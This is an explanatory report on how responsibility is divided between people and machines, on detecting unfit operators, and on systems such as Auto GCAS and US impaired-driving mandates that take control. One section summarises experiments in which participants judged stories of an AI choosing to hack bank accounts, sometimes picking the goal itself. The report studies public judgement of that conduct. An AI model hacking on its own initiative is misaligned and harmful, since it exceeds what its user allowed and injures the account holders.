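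The first measures how much of the relevant information came from the person. In their example, an alert alone would put the probability of a real problem at 72 percent, while the person's own observation alone would put it at 1 percent. Combining the two correctly gives 8 percent. The measure compares how far this combined estimate lies from the other two, using a standard distance between probability distributions:

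human share of the information = distance from machine-only estimate / (distance from machine-only estimate + distance from human-only estimate)

The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so the human share is 79 percent.

The second measure is how reasonable the chosen action was:

reasonableness = exp(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

In the example, dismissing the alert has an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for acting on it. Dismissing it is therefore the best action and scores 1, even though the alert turned out to be right and dismissing it lost 20 points. Unlike the average share, this measure distinguishes a bad decision from bad luck.

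Both measures describe how an ideal person would have interpreted the evidence, so someone who dismissed the alert out of habit, without looking at the evidence, would need a different assessment. The reasonableness score also depends on the units used to value each action. If the chosen action is worth 0.24 less than the best one, it scores 0.79. In units a tenth the size, the same difference becomes 2.4 and the score drops to 0.09. Investigators would need a fixed scale for these values to compare two cases.

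Civil courts usually treat a cause as certain if it is more probable than not. Under the doctrine of comparative responsibility, they can instead divide damages according to each party's contribution. Douer and Meyer offer their measures to help with such judgements.

### One accident and several measures

Suppose the cart's software wrongly advises "go" while a pedestrian is stepping into the street. The operator follows the advice, and the cart hits the pedestrian. The operator would have waited if the software had advised it, or if they had been working without the software.

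Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each contribution came to being decisive, or pivotal. They define a degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this contribution alone decided the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes must change before any single vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote already decides the result and scores 1.

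The operator scores 1 for the accident, because waiting would have prevented it. The software also scores 1, because different advice would have led the operator to wait. If the operator had instead chosen "go" without seeing the software's advice, and the cart had been built to go whenever either of them chose "go", neither could have prevented the accident alone, and each would score ½.

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they knew beforehand, and they deliberately leave intentions out of the definition. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If the cart's operator reasonably believed that one "go" in 1,000 would cause a collision, their blame is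 1/1,000. If they should have looked at the video, and it clearly showed the pedestrian, their blame is 1.

Douer and Meyer consider pivotality of limited use to designers because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, whereas a designer wants a measure that averages over future events. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) offers such a measure. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that shows how changing one variable would affect the others. An action's blameworthiness is how much it raises the probability of harm compared with an alternative. If carts hit someone at 3 in 100,000 crossings with the software and at 1 in 100,000 with operators alone, deploying the software has a blameworthiness of 2 in 100,000. The measure reduces this figure if the software saves time or money.

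For a single error, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin ask whether a person working alone would also have made it. If not, the error was avoidable, and the AI and whoever designed its rule for asking for help are responsible. If so, the error was inevitable, and the person is responsible if the AI referred the case to them. Otherwise, the AI and the designer are responsible.

They tested this on chest X-rays, with a weaker image classifier as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. Of 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and not referred, and 2 were inevitable and referred. Asking for help would not have prevented the 83 unreferred errors, more than half of the total, but the scheme still assigns responsibility for them to the AI and its designer. That responsibility is for neglecting the duty to ask for help rather than for causing the errors.

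Read literally, the scheme clears the cart's operator of responsibility. The operator would have waited without the software, so the accident was avoidable. The definitions don't separately cover a person who is given the decision and then misled by the machine's advice.

A further measure counts the options that one party takes away from another. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, designed it for traffic, where even standing still affects others:

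reduction = (safe moves left if the party had made its default move − safe moves actually left) / safe moves left if the party had made its default move

If the cart had waited, the pedestrian would have had six safe moves. The cart went, leaving two, which is four fewer, so its score is 4/6, or 0.67. The measure treats the cart as one unit, so it doesn't divide responsibility between the operator and the software.

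The result depends heavily on the default move, which represents the norm for that situation. If the cart had the right of way and its default was to go, it would by definition score 0 for the same accident. In one of George and colleagues' examples, a vehicle that moves one cell forward scores 0.17 if the norm is to stand still, but −0.25 if the norm is to move two cells. In the second case, the move counts as courteous because it leaves the other vehicle more room than expected.

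The measure also fails when two parties block the same moves. If two carts each block the pedestrian's only way forward, removing just one leaves the way blocked, so both score 0. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the reduction for groups, which gives the two carts a positive score together. The original measure worked only on a grid with 17 possible moves. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends it to continuous movement and also uses it to guide an agent's decisions in advance.

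| Measure | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility Quantification, over many crossings | 0.29 | No separate share |
| Pivotality | 1 | 1 |
| Avoidable or inevitable error | Not responsible | Responsible, with its designer |
| Reduction of safe moves, if the norm is to wait | 0.67 for the whole cart | 0.67 for the whole cart |

The measures disagree because each compares the accident with a different alternative: another choice by the operator, a team without the software, or a cart that follows the norm. An investigator who chose the measure after the accident could pick one that blames the operator or one that doesn't.

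### How people assign cause and blame

Juries and the public don't calculate any of these numbers. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with people in the UK and the US to find out how they judge such cases. Participants read a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, the story varied in how much the AI decided for itself:

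| Version of the story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants held the user mainly responsible when the user ordered the crime, and the AI mainly responsible when the AI chose it. But they gave a user who chose neither the goal nor the method almost half the maximum rating for cause and blame. Unlike Douer and Meyer's formula, these ratings don't follow a person's unique contribution.

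Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. A person who chose to hack received an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. When one party ordered the hacking and the other obeyed, the person received about 87 in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants see an AI as less free to refuse. A purely causal measure would give a person and a machine the same score if they did the same thing in the same circumstances.

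The user's causal rating also depended on how the story described the AI. In the version where the AI chose the crime, the rating fell from 51 to 25 when the story presented the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, even though the user's actions were the same. Lawyers could exploit this, since describing a machine's components in detail might make its operator look less responsible.

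The experiments asked about one fictional crime, and earlier findings are mixed. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, people blamed the system more than the human in studies of autonomous vehicles, but judged the two about equally in a healthcare study.

Their fourth experiment comes closest to the moral crumple zone. In one version, the user left the AI unsupervised, and the company that developed it had skipped safety tests. Participants rated the user as less of a cause than in the story without the developer, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. People therefore don't always blame the nearest person, at least when the story names another human who was at fault. But this user had no assigned duty to watch the machine. People might judge a safety driver or a weapon operator, who does have that duty, more harshly for the same inattention.

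## Deciding that an operator is unfit

Lawless and colleagues hope for machines that could notice an operator's inattention in time to prevent an accident, instead of leaving people to argue about blame afterwards. Besides trains and aircraft, they mention Toyota's plan for a car that leaves the driver in control but steps in when the driver is distracted or drunk. Toyota's head of research, Gill Pratt, compared the car to a "guardian angel".

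An operator is unfit at a given moment if they cannot or will not perform their role safely. A pilot who has fainted and a copilot who wants to crash the plane are both unfit, but a camera that checks for closed eyes would detect only the pilot.

### Five kinds of unfitness

| Kind | Example | What a machine could observe | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | A pilot faints | Closed eyes, a slumped head, no use of the controls, missed prompts | Something blocks the camera |
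| Impairment | A driver is drunk or nearly asleep | Alcohol in the breath or skin, long eyelid closures, weaving | A passenger's breath, glare, a crosswind |
| Inattention | A driver reads a message | Gaze away from the road, late reactions | The driver is checking a hazard at the roadside |
| Overload | An operator has too many drones to supervise | Changes in heart or brain signals, skipped tasks, slow replies | Excitement or physical effort |
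| Malice | A copilot steers towards a mountain | Commands that contradict the mission | An emergency that the machine doesn't know about |

The same sign can also point to several kinds of unfitness. *Driver Impairment and Privacy*, from the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that an alert from a driver-facing camera may result from drinking, drowsiness, distraction or emotional stress. But a drunk driver may show none of the usual signs.

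Impairment has no sharp boundary either. The legal limit in most US states is 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, but alcohol can affect driving skills at lower levels, according to *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. Even an accurate sensor set to the legal limit would therefore pass a driver at 0.07 who may drive worse than usual.

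Overload can stay hidden for a while because a busy operator may maintain good results by working harder. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological and behavioural data to classify people's mental workload during a simulated surveillance task. In another experiment, people did several computer tasks at once while a near-infrared sensor measured their brain activity. Rauffet also designed assistance that depends on the operator's measured workload. This is a sensible use of an uncertain signal because unneeded help usually does little harm. Workload is harder to measure in real cockpits, where heat, movement and fear also affect the heart.

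### Why malice is the hardest to detect

A malicious operator may be sober, rested, highly competent, attentive to the instruments and quick to respond to prompts. The copilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings flight in 2015, killing all 150 people aboard, was conscious and able to operate the controls, so sensors that monitor the body would have detected little.

That leaves the machine to judge the operator by their commands. Lawless and colleagues suggest that a machine could put an aircraft into a safe mode when a copilot threatens it. But a command that contradicts the mission can be right. Pilots descend steeply if the cabin loses pressure, and a machine with a faulty pressure sensor would not detect the reason for the descent.

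Lawless and colleagues also recount a case in which the operator was right to contradict the machine. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received five warnings from a computer system that the United States had launched missiles. He reported a false alarm, and sunlight on clouds had in fact triggered the satellite's launch detection. A machine programmed to treat disagreement as a sign of unfitness would have removed Petrov when his judgment was needed.

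Malicious operators also have a reason to hide their intent, and they can find out what the machine measures. A drunk driver may try to look sober, but being drunk makes this harder. Tests with volunteers who act out an attack are therefore weak evidence of how often a machine would catch a real attacker, and real attacks are too rare to provide many examples.

A machine can judge the command instead of the operator's motives. An aircraft could refuse to fly into a mountain whether the pilot is suicidal, confused or asleep on the controls. It would need a good map and a list of exceptions, but it would not have to work out what the pilot wants. This works only for commands that are dangerous in almost any circumstances. It would not stop a drone operator who follows an approved route to photograph something for an enemy.

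### How well the sensors work

Alcohol sensors show how long it can take to get a technology from the laboratory to the road. In 2008, NHTSA and a car-industry coalition began to develop one sensor that samples the driver's breath and another that measures alcohol through the skin when the driver touches it. Several states have since tested breath sensors in their own vehicles, but drivers have to direct their breath at the sensor. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, says that no car in production can measure, without any action by the people inside, whether a driver has reached the limit of 0.08.

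Two reviews of detection technology that NHTSA published in 2024 found no product on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Most of the devices they covered were at an early stage of research or were not meant for vehicles. Cameras that watch the driver are more common, but their makers mostly intend them to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. Drowsiness is probably easier for a camera to detect than alcohol impairment, because the eyelids close as a person falls asleep, while alcohol affects the face and eyes less directly.

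Regulators also need a test that gives the same result every time. For breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, so every sensor can receive the same dose. NHTSA has no equivalent for cameras that infer drunkenness from a driver's face and steering, and would have to develop new tests for them.

The agency has not decided how accurate a detector must be. It knows that 99.9 percent accuracy would still leave a very large number of errors, and it is not aware of any technology claimed to come close to that figure. Even such a high score may be inadequate because almost everyone the detector checks is fit.

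### When a takeover is worth it

A machine that wants to do the least harm on average should take over when

P(unfit | signal) × harm avoided > P(fit | signal) × harm of a wrongful takeover

P(unfit | signal) is the probability that the operator is unfit, given the sensor readings. The harm avoided is the expected harm if an unfit operator stays in control, minus the expected harm if the machine takes over. It is zero if the machine would do no better than the operator.

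Suppose that one operator in 10,000 is unfit, and that a detector raises the alarm for 99 percent of unfit operators and 1 percent of fit ones. Among a million operators, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are unfit and wrongly flag 9,999 who are fit. Only about 1 percent of its alarms would be true, with 101 false alarms for every true one. Taking control from the operator at every alarm would therefore reduce overall harm only if a correct takeover prevents more than 101 times the harm that a wrongful one causes.

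In a laboratory test on 100 drunk and 100 sober volunteers, the same detector would catch 99 of the drunk ones and raise one false alarm, so 99 percent of its alarms would be true. On the road, the share of true alarms drops to 1 percent even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Glare, sunglasses and bumpy roads could also make errors more frequent.

The calculation also helps explain why a detector is easier to justify for a group in which unfitness is common. US courts and states can require people convicted of drunk driving to fit an ignition interlock, which requires a breath test before the car will start. NHTSA considers these devices proven for such drivers. If one in 100 of their trips would otherwise involve drunk driving, half of the example detector's alarms would be correct.

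More evidence can improve the odds for everyone else. The table continues the example with a million operators, on the assumption that an unfit operator misses 90% of prompts such as "press the button" and a fit operator misses 1%.

| Evidence | Unfit operators | Fit operators | Share unfit | Harm avoided must exceed harm of error by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 101 |
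| Two alarms with unrelated errors | 98 | 100 | 49% | 1.02 |
| Two alarms, when half of all false alarms recur | 98 | 5,000 | 2% | 51 |
| One alarm and a missed prompt | 89 | 100 | 47% | 1.1 |
| One alarm and an answered prompt | 10 | 9,899 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A second alarm is very informative if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, but much less so if their errors have the same cause. A camera that mistakes someone's narrow eyes for sleepiness will make the same mistake a second later, just as Petrov's five warnings all came from the same misreading of sunlight. A breath sensor and a camera together are therefore better evidence than two readings from the camera.

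Frequent checks can also cause more mistaken takeovers if a single alarm is enough to trigger one. A detector that checks a fit operator once a minute, with an independent 1 percent chance of error each time, has a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm within an hour. To avoid this, the machine has to require several alarms close together, so it reacts later.

The prompt has the advantage of testing the operator directly. An unconscious pilot can't press the button, but a drunk driver often can, and a malicious copilot certainly can. An answer is therefore good evidence that the operator isn't incapacitated, but it doesn't help rule out malice. Waiting for the answer also takes time, and a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 150 metres in five seconds.

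A machine can respond in stages when an operator may be unfit. It can sound a warning after one alarm, slow down after a missed prompt, and take over only if the operator still doesn't react. A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken takeover, so weaker evidence can justify a warning.

This calculation gives a different result for malice because malice is so rare. If one flight in 100 million had a malicious pilot, only about one in a million alarms from the same detector would be true. A wrongful takeover of an airliner could kill everyone aboard, so the harm prevented by a correct takeover would never be close to a million times as great.

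### Warnings in Europe, lockouts in the United States

The European Union requires cars to warn drivers, but not to overrule them. New cars have needed a drowsiness warning since July 2024. *European Cars Now Must Track Drivers’ Eye Movements In Name Of Safety* (Kresak, 2026) reports that since 7 July 2026 they have also needed a distraction warning that tracks the driver's eyes and head. Martin Krantz, who runs the Swedish supplier Smart Eye, told Kresak that drivers may look at the speedometer for perhaps two seconds before the car warns them, but that looking at a phone can trigger the warning immediately. The limits depend on speed, and a driver who watches the road while thinking about work would not exceed them.

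In the US, Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act orders NHTSA to require technology in new passenger cars that passively detects whether a driver may be impaired, whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or both, and that can "prevent or limit" driving if so. A sober driver who is close to falling asleep could fail the impairment test but pass the alcohol test, while a habitual drinker who steers well could do the reverse.

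NHTSA missed the 15 November 2024 deadline for issuing the rule. The law allows an extension of up to three years if a standard can't yet meet the general requirements for car safety rules, which include being practicable and having objective tests. So far the agency has only asked the public for information, in a January 2024 notice that drew more than 3,000 comments. It had not formally proposed a rule by late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical column. NHTSA has also sought approval for a study of a dashboard light that would warn about drunk driving. No car has to have the technology yet, and manufacturers will have two or three years to comply once the rule is final.

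Congress is divided over Section 24220, which directs NHTSA to issue a rule requiring new cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. In 2025, Dingell and Lujan pressed the agency to carry out the law in full (*Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, 2025). In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for the rule (Hoodline, *D.C. pushes car kill switch plan that could stop you from driving drunk*, 2026). In April, Roy proposed repealing Section 24220 (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026).

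Opponents then had more success in committee. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that in June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would block funds for the rule. McGreevy's *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that in July Representative Scott Perry was promoting a separate repeal bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting its own transport spending bill in mid-November. The mandate therefore remains law, but there is no standard to enforce.

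### Does the US mandate pass the decision rule?

NHTSA's report has most of the numbers for a rough estimate of how often drivers are impaired by alcohol. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year and drove while impaired by alcohol about 127 million times in 2020. If each of those episodes was one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involved an impaired driver.

According to NHTSA, a detector with 99.9 percent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year. If it were wrong on one trip in 1,000, however, it would make about 227 million errors, nearly all of them lockouts of sober drivers. At that rate, a person who drives twice a day would be wrongly locked out about every 16 months, and there would be nine wrongful lockouts for every five correct ones.

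Drunk driving does so much harm that lockouts could still be worth it. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which a driver was at or above the limit, about 30 percent of all road deaths. The Star-Telegram reports NHTSA's figure for impaired-driving deaths in 2024 as 11,904. NHTSA estimates that the alcohol-related deaths in 2023 cost society about $165 billion, which is roughly $1,300 for each of the 127 million episodes of impaired driving.

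With 99.9 percent accuracy, lockouts would then do more good than harm if a wrongful one did less than about $730 of harm on average. With 99 percent accuracy, the threshold falls to about $70. Many wrongful lockouts would lead to nothing worse than a taxi fare or a late arrival, so lockouts could be worthwhile overall even if most of the detector's alarms were false. The number of errors alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the mandate is a good idea.

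The estimate is crude. The figures come from different years and leave out injuries, and the calculation assumes that a driver who can't start one car doesn't take another. It also assumes that errors are equally likely on every trip, although a sensor is most likely to be wrong about drivers close to the limit. Locking out a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.079 may count as wrongful in law, but keeping them off the road does some good.

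An average also hides the worst cases. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that some people need the car to escape a threat to their safety. The decision rule adds the harm of locking them out to everyone else's harm, so a benefit to strangers can outweigh it. A designer who finds that unacceptable could let any driver override the lockout in an emergency, but drunk drivers would then use the override too.

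The timing of the alarm also matters. NHTSA thinks a lockout is likely to work before the car has moved. Once the car is moving, stopping it in its lane could cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. The Future of Privacy Forum lists milder responses that would also fit the words "prevent or limit": a warning, a lower top speed, extra steps to start the car, or a message to a contact the owner has chosen.

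A driver who is wrongly locked out also needs a way to regain use of the car. The trade publication CBT News objects that no federal rule provides for an appeal, a time limit or a review by a person. NHTSA has not yet proposed its rule, so it could still include these. A second breath test after a few minutes would be a simple form of appeal, provided it used a different sensor from the one that gave the wrong reading.

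### Privacy, disability and bias

Critics of the US mandate object to surveillance even if the sensors are accurate. Blaze Media, which has published several columns against the mandate, reports supporters' reply that police could not shut a car down remotely, but argues that once every car has the hardware, only a political decision prevents other uses. MADD's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, stresses that the systems are unrelated to police breathalyzers. In Europe, Krantz likewise says that the cars will not report anyone to the police, though car makers will differ in what they do.

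Police might use a record of a driver's intoxication, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that insurers might want it to set premiums. Processing the data in the car and deleting it soon afterwards would address much of this concern. But drivers need the record to dispute a lockout, and regulators need it to check how often the system is wrong. One compromise would be to keep the data in the car for a short period and let only the driver release it.

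Disabled drivers could face more false alarms. A camera system may classify someone with a drooping eyelid as sleepy, and someone who uses hand controls may not steer in the way the software treats as normal. *SB 1313*, Californian legislation on driver monitoring, makes an exception for modifications under the Americans with Disabilities Act. This lets disabled drivers adapt the car but does not protect them if they become drowsy. A system that compares each driver with their own usual behaviour would serve them better. However, it would have to store that behaviour, and it might learn to treat a habitual drinker's driving as normal.

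An average error rate can hide this kind of bias. Suppose a detector raises false alarms on 1 percent of trips overall, but on 0.5 percent of trips for 95 percent of drivers and on 10.5 percent for the other 5 percent. At two trips a day, a driver in the larger group would get about four false alarms a year, and a driver in the smaller group about 77. The Future of Privacy Forum wants regulators to test whether the technology is fair as well as accurate. To find such a gap, regulators would have to measure false alarms separately for each group and test enough disabled drivers to get a reliable figure.

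## When the machine takes control

Even when an alarm about the operator is reliable, the machine could respond in several ways. It can warn the operator, limit their commands, share control with them, take over for a few seconds, or bring the whole system to a safe state in which nobody has to steer. These options differ in who can cancel the intervention and when the operator regains control.

| Form | Example | Can the operator cancel it? | When full control returns |
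|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An airliner's collision system recommends a climb | Yes, by ignoring it | The pilot never loses it |
| Limit | Train protection brakes a speeding train | Usually not while the train is too fast | When the speed is back under the limit |
| Shared control | A filter mixes safe commands with the pilot's | Not by pushing the stick harder | As the aircraft moves away from the limit |
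| Brief takeover | A fighter jet pulls itself out of a dive | Yes, the pilot can switch the system off | Once the jet is clear of the ground |
| Safe state | An aircraft lands itself, or a car stops | Usually, if the operator is able to act | After the landing or stop, unless the operator cancels |

Lawless also argues that if a machine detects complacency, malice or strong emotion in the team, it should express its reservations before the team makes a mistake. This objection is only a warning, but it gives the operator a chance to supply whatever the machine has missed.

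### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Run-time assurance is a general design for machines that overrule their operators. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its usual parts. The primary controller operates the system, and may be a person, a neural network or any other controller too complex to verify fully. A monitor watches the system's state and the primary controller's commands. If a command would make the system unsafe, a backup controller replaces or changes it. All other commands pass through unchanged.

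This design lets engineers concentrate on verifying the monitor and the backup. Nobody can test a pilot or a neural network in every situation, but a fixed manoeuvre such as "level the wings and pull up" is simple enough to analyse thoroughly. The analysis gets no harder when the primary controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it after every software update. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the design adds to confidence in a primary controller but can't fully replace it.

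The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed, so checking whether something has already gone wrong is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. A car travelling at 30 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 7.5 metres a second every second, needs 60 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the monitor has to act at least 66 metres from the wall.

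*Responsible (use of) AI* (Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to find that point. An explicit monitor uses a formula for the boundary between safe and unsafe states, like the stopping distance above. An implicit monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checks that it works. The backup can be a fixed response, such as full braking, or the smallest change to the operator's command that keeps the system safe, such as changing lanes. Fixed responses are easier to verify but can be needlessly drastic.

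Either kind of monitor is only as reliable as its model of the world. On an icy road, where the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, the same car needs 150 metres to stop, so a monitor that assumed a dry road would brake far too late.

### How a fighter jet avoids the ground

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force introduced on the F-16 in 2014. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or lose track of which way is up. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

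The system works roughly as follows:

1. It calculates the path the jet would take if it rolled its wings level at that moment and pulled up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
2. It compares this escape path with a digital map of the terrain ahead.
3. While the escape path clears the ground with time to spare, it leaves the pilot alone, even in a steep dive.
4. When almost no time remains, it carries out the manoeuvre.
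5. When the jet is clear of the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

Suppose a jet is flying at 600 feet a second in a 30-degree dive, losing 300 feet of height every second. Pulling up at 5 g takes roughly another 375 feet. If the jet first needs a second to roll level, the manoeuvre has to start at least 675 feet above flat ground. Adding two seconds of margin would raise that to 1,275 feet, and the system would then interrupt a pilot who had planned to pull out at 1,000 feet.

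The designers wanted to avoid such interruptions. They gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, describes the second requirement by saying the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". Ranking this above preventing collisions makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and they probably would if it kept spoiling their attack runs. Lyons and colleagues add that if a pilot is already pulling up at more than 5 g, the system follows the pilot's stronger command.

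Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him to recover as he passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At the rate the jet was falling, all three calls came within about four seconds. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

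By November 2023 the system had saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to Lyons and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22 stealth fighters, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that only one of the F-22 saves, from 2020, is completely confirmed. In that case a disoriented pilot lost control, and the jet was about 2,600 feet above the ground when it recovered.

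It is usually hard to prove that a safety device prevented an accident, because the operator might have recovered without it. The evidence is stronger here because the system intervenes late. If it waits until only an immediate pull-up can save the jet, a pilot who hasn't started one is very unlikely to recover alone.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. If that is right, the system could prevent about 74 percent of all F-16 deaths, but only on jets that carry it. According to Popular Science, about two thirds of F-16s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and all active F-22s do.

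Auto GCAS responds to the jet's path, so it doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is unfit. This avoids most of the false alarms that detectors of drunk or sleepy drivers produce. Waiting gives the system much better evidence, because a healthy pilot may often have half-closed eyes but almost never flies within a second of a crash without reacting.

Auto GCAS can pull up an unconscious pilot's jet but can't land the jet, so the pilot has to wake up before the fuel runs out. It also can't stop a pilot who wants to crash, because that pilot can turn it off first.

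### Sharing control near the limit

Auto GCAS switches completely from the pilot to the backup. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler design, called Guardrails, on a modified F-16. Like Auto GCAS, it simulates a backup manoeuvre and calculates how close the jet would come to a limit on the way. It then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

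When the jet is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

Suppose the jet must stay above 5,000 feet and the backup manoeuvre would take it down to 5,200 before it climbed, leaving a margin of 200 feet. If λ rises evenly from 0 at a margin of 500 feet to 1 at no margin, λ is 0.6 at 200 feet. If the pilot pushes the nose fully down (−1) while the backup pulls fully up (+1), the combined command is −0.4 + 0.6, or +0.2, which gently raises the jet's nose.

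Trautman showed that averaging two safe commands can steer a wheelchair into a pillar. Guardrails also averages commands, but its weights change with the danger. A wheelchair using this method might at first head towards the pillar, but as the margin shrank, the backup's share would grow until the wheelchair turned away. This works only if the backup can still avoid the pillar from wherever the average has taken the wheelchair, so the system keeps recalculating the margin.

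Singletary and colleagues ran 14 test scenarios over five flights. The limits included a minimum and maximum altitude, a virtual fence and the g-force on the aircraft. Pilots tried to break them, and Guardrails enforced them every time. As far as the researchers know, this was the first use of this kind of control on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft. Fourteen successes show that the method can work on a real jet, but they are little evidence about rare failures. Under aviation rules, a failure is "extremely improbable" only if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour.

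Shared control lets the pilot continue the mission, whereas a full takeover interrupts it. But a pilot may find a gradual loss of control harder to notice than a sudden one.

### Landing, stopping and braking

Some systems take over for longer because they are designed for cases where the operator won't come back. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved for a light aircraft in 2020, can land a plane without a pilot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on the weather, terrain and remaining fuel, and announces its plans to air traffic control in a synthetic voice. After landing, it brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

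Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system started by itself, sent controllers an automated message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the plane safely near Denver. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but they chose to leave the system on and monitor it. Their company said they were dealing with cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained loss of pressure. The message was wrong, but the takeover still helped the pilots, and the error was much less dangerous because they could have cancelled the landing.

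The equivalent for drivers is an emergency stop. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist, for example, reacts when the driver stops steering, braking and accelerating. It sounds warnings, jolts the brakes to rouse the driver, and then stops the car with its hazard lights flashing. A driver who wakes up can cancel the stop by taking the controls.

International rules for cars that steer themselves in a motorway lane work in a similar way. If the car asks the driver to take over and gets no response, it must wait at least ten seconds in normal conditions before it begins to stop. It should then generally decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car covers 300 metres during a ten-second wait and about another 113 while braking at that limit. The wait is acceptable only because the car can keep driving safely in the meantime. If the driver of an ordinary car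 faints on a bend, the car may have to intervene in less than ten seconds.

Railways have used automatic takeovers for much longer than cars have. In *Digital Train Control*, Milburn and Erskine (2019) distinguish automatic train protection, which supervises whoever is driving, from automatic train operation, which drives the train. Many countries use automatic protection widely to guard against human error, while automatic operation is less common. They describe carmakers as catching up with the railways through features such as automatic emergency braking.

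Train protection systems calculate how fast a train can go and still stop in time. A train travelling at 144 km/h that decelerates at 0.8 m/s² needs a kilometre to stop. If it is only 500 metres from a red signal, it must be going no faster than about 102 km/h. The system typically warns a driver who is going too fast, then applies the brakes. In 2019, Lawless and colleagues proposed letting a train take over from a driver who reaches unsafe speeds, which railways with this equipment already did.

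Trains are also an easy case because they have a simple safe state. A stopped train is usually safe, though not in a burning tunnel. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a plane has to land before it can stop.

### Giving control back

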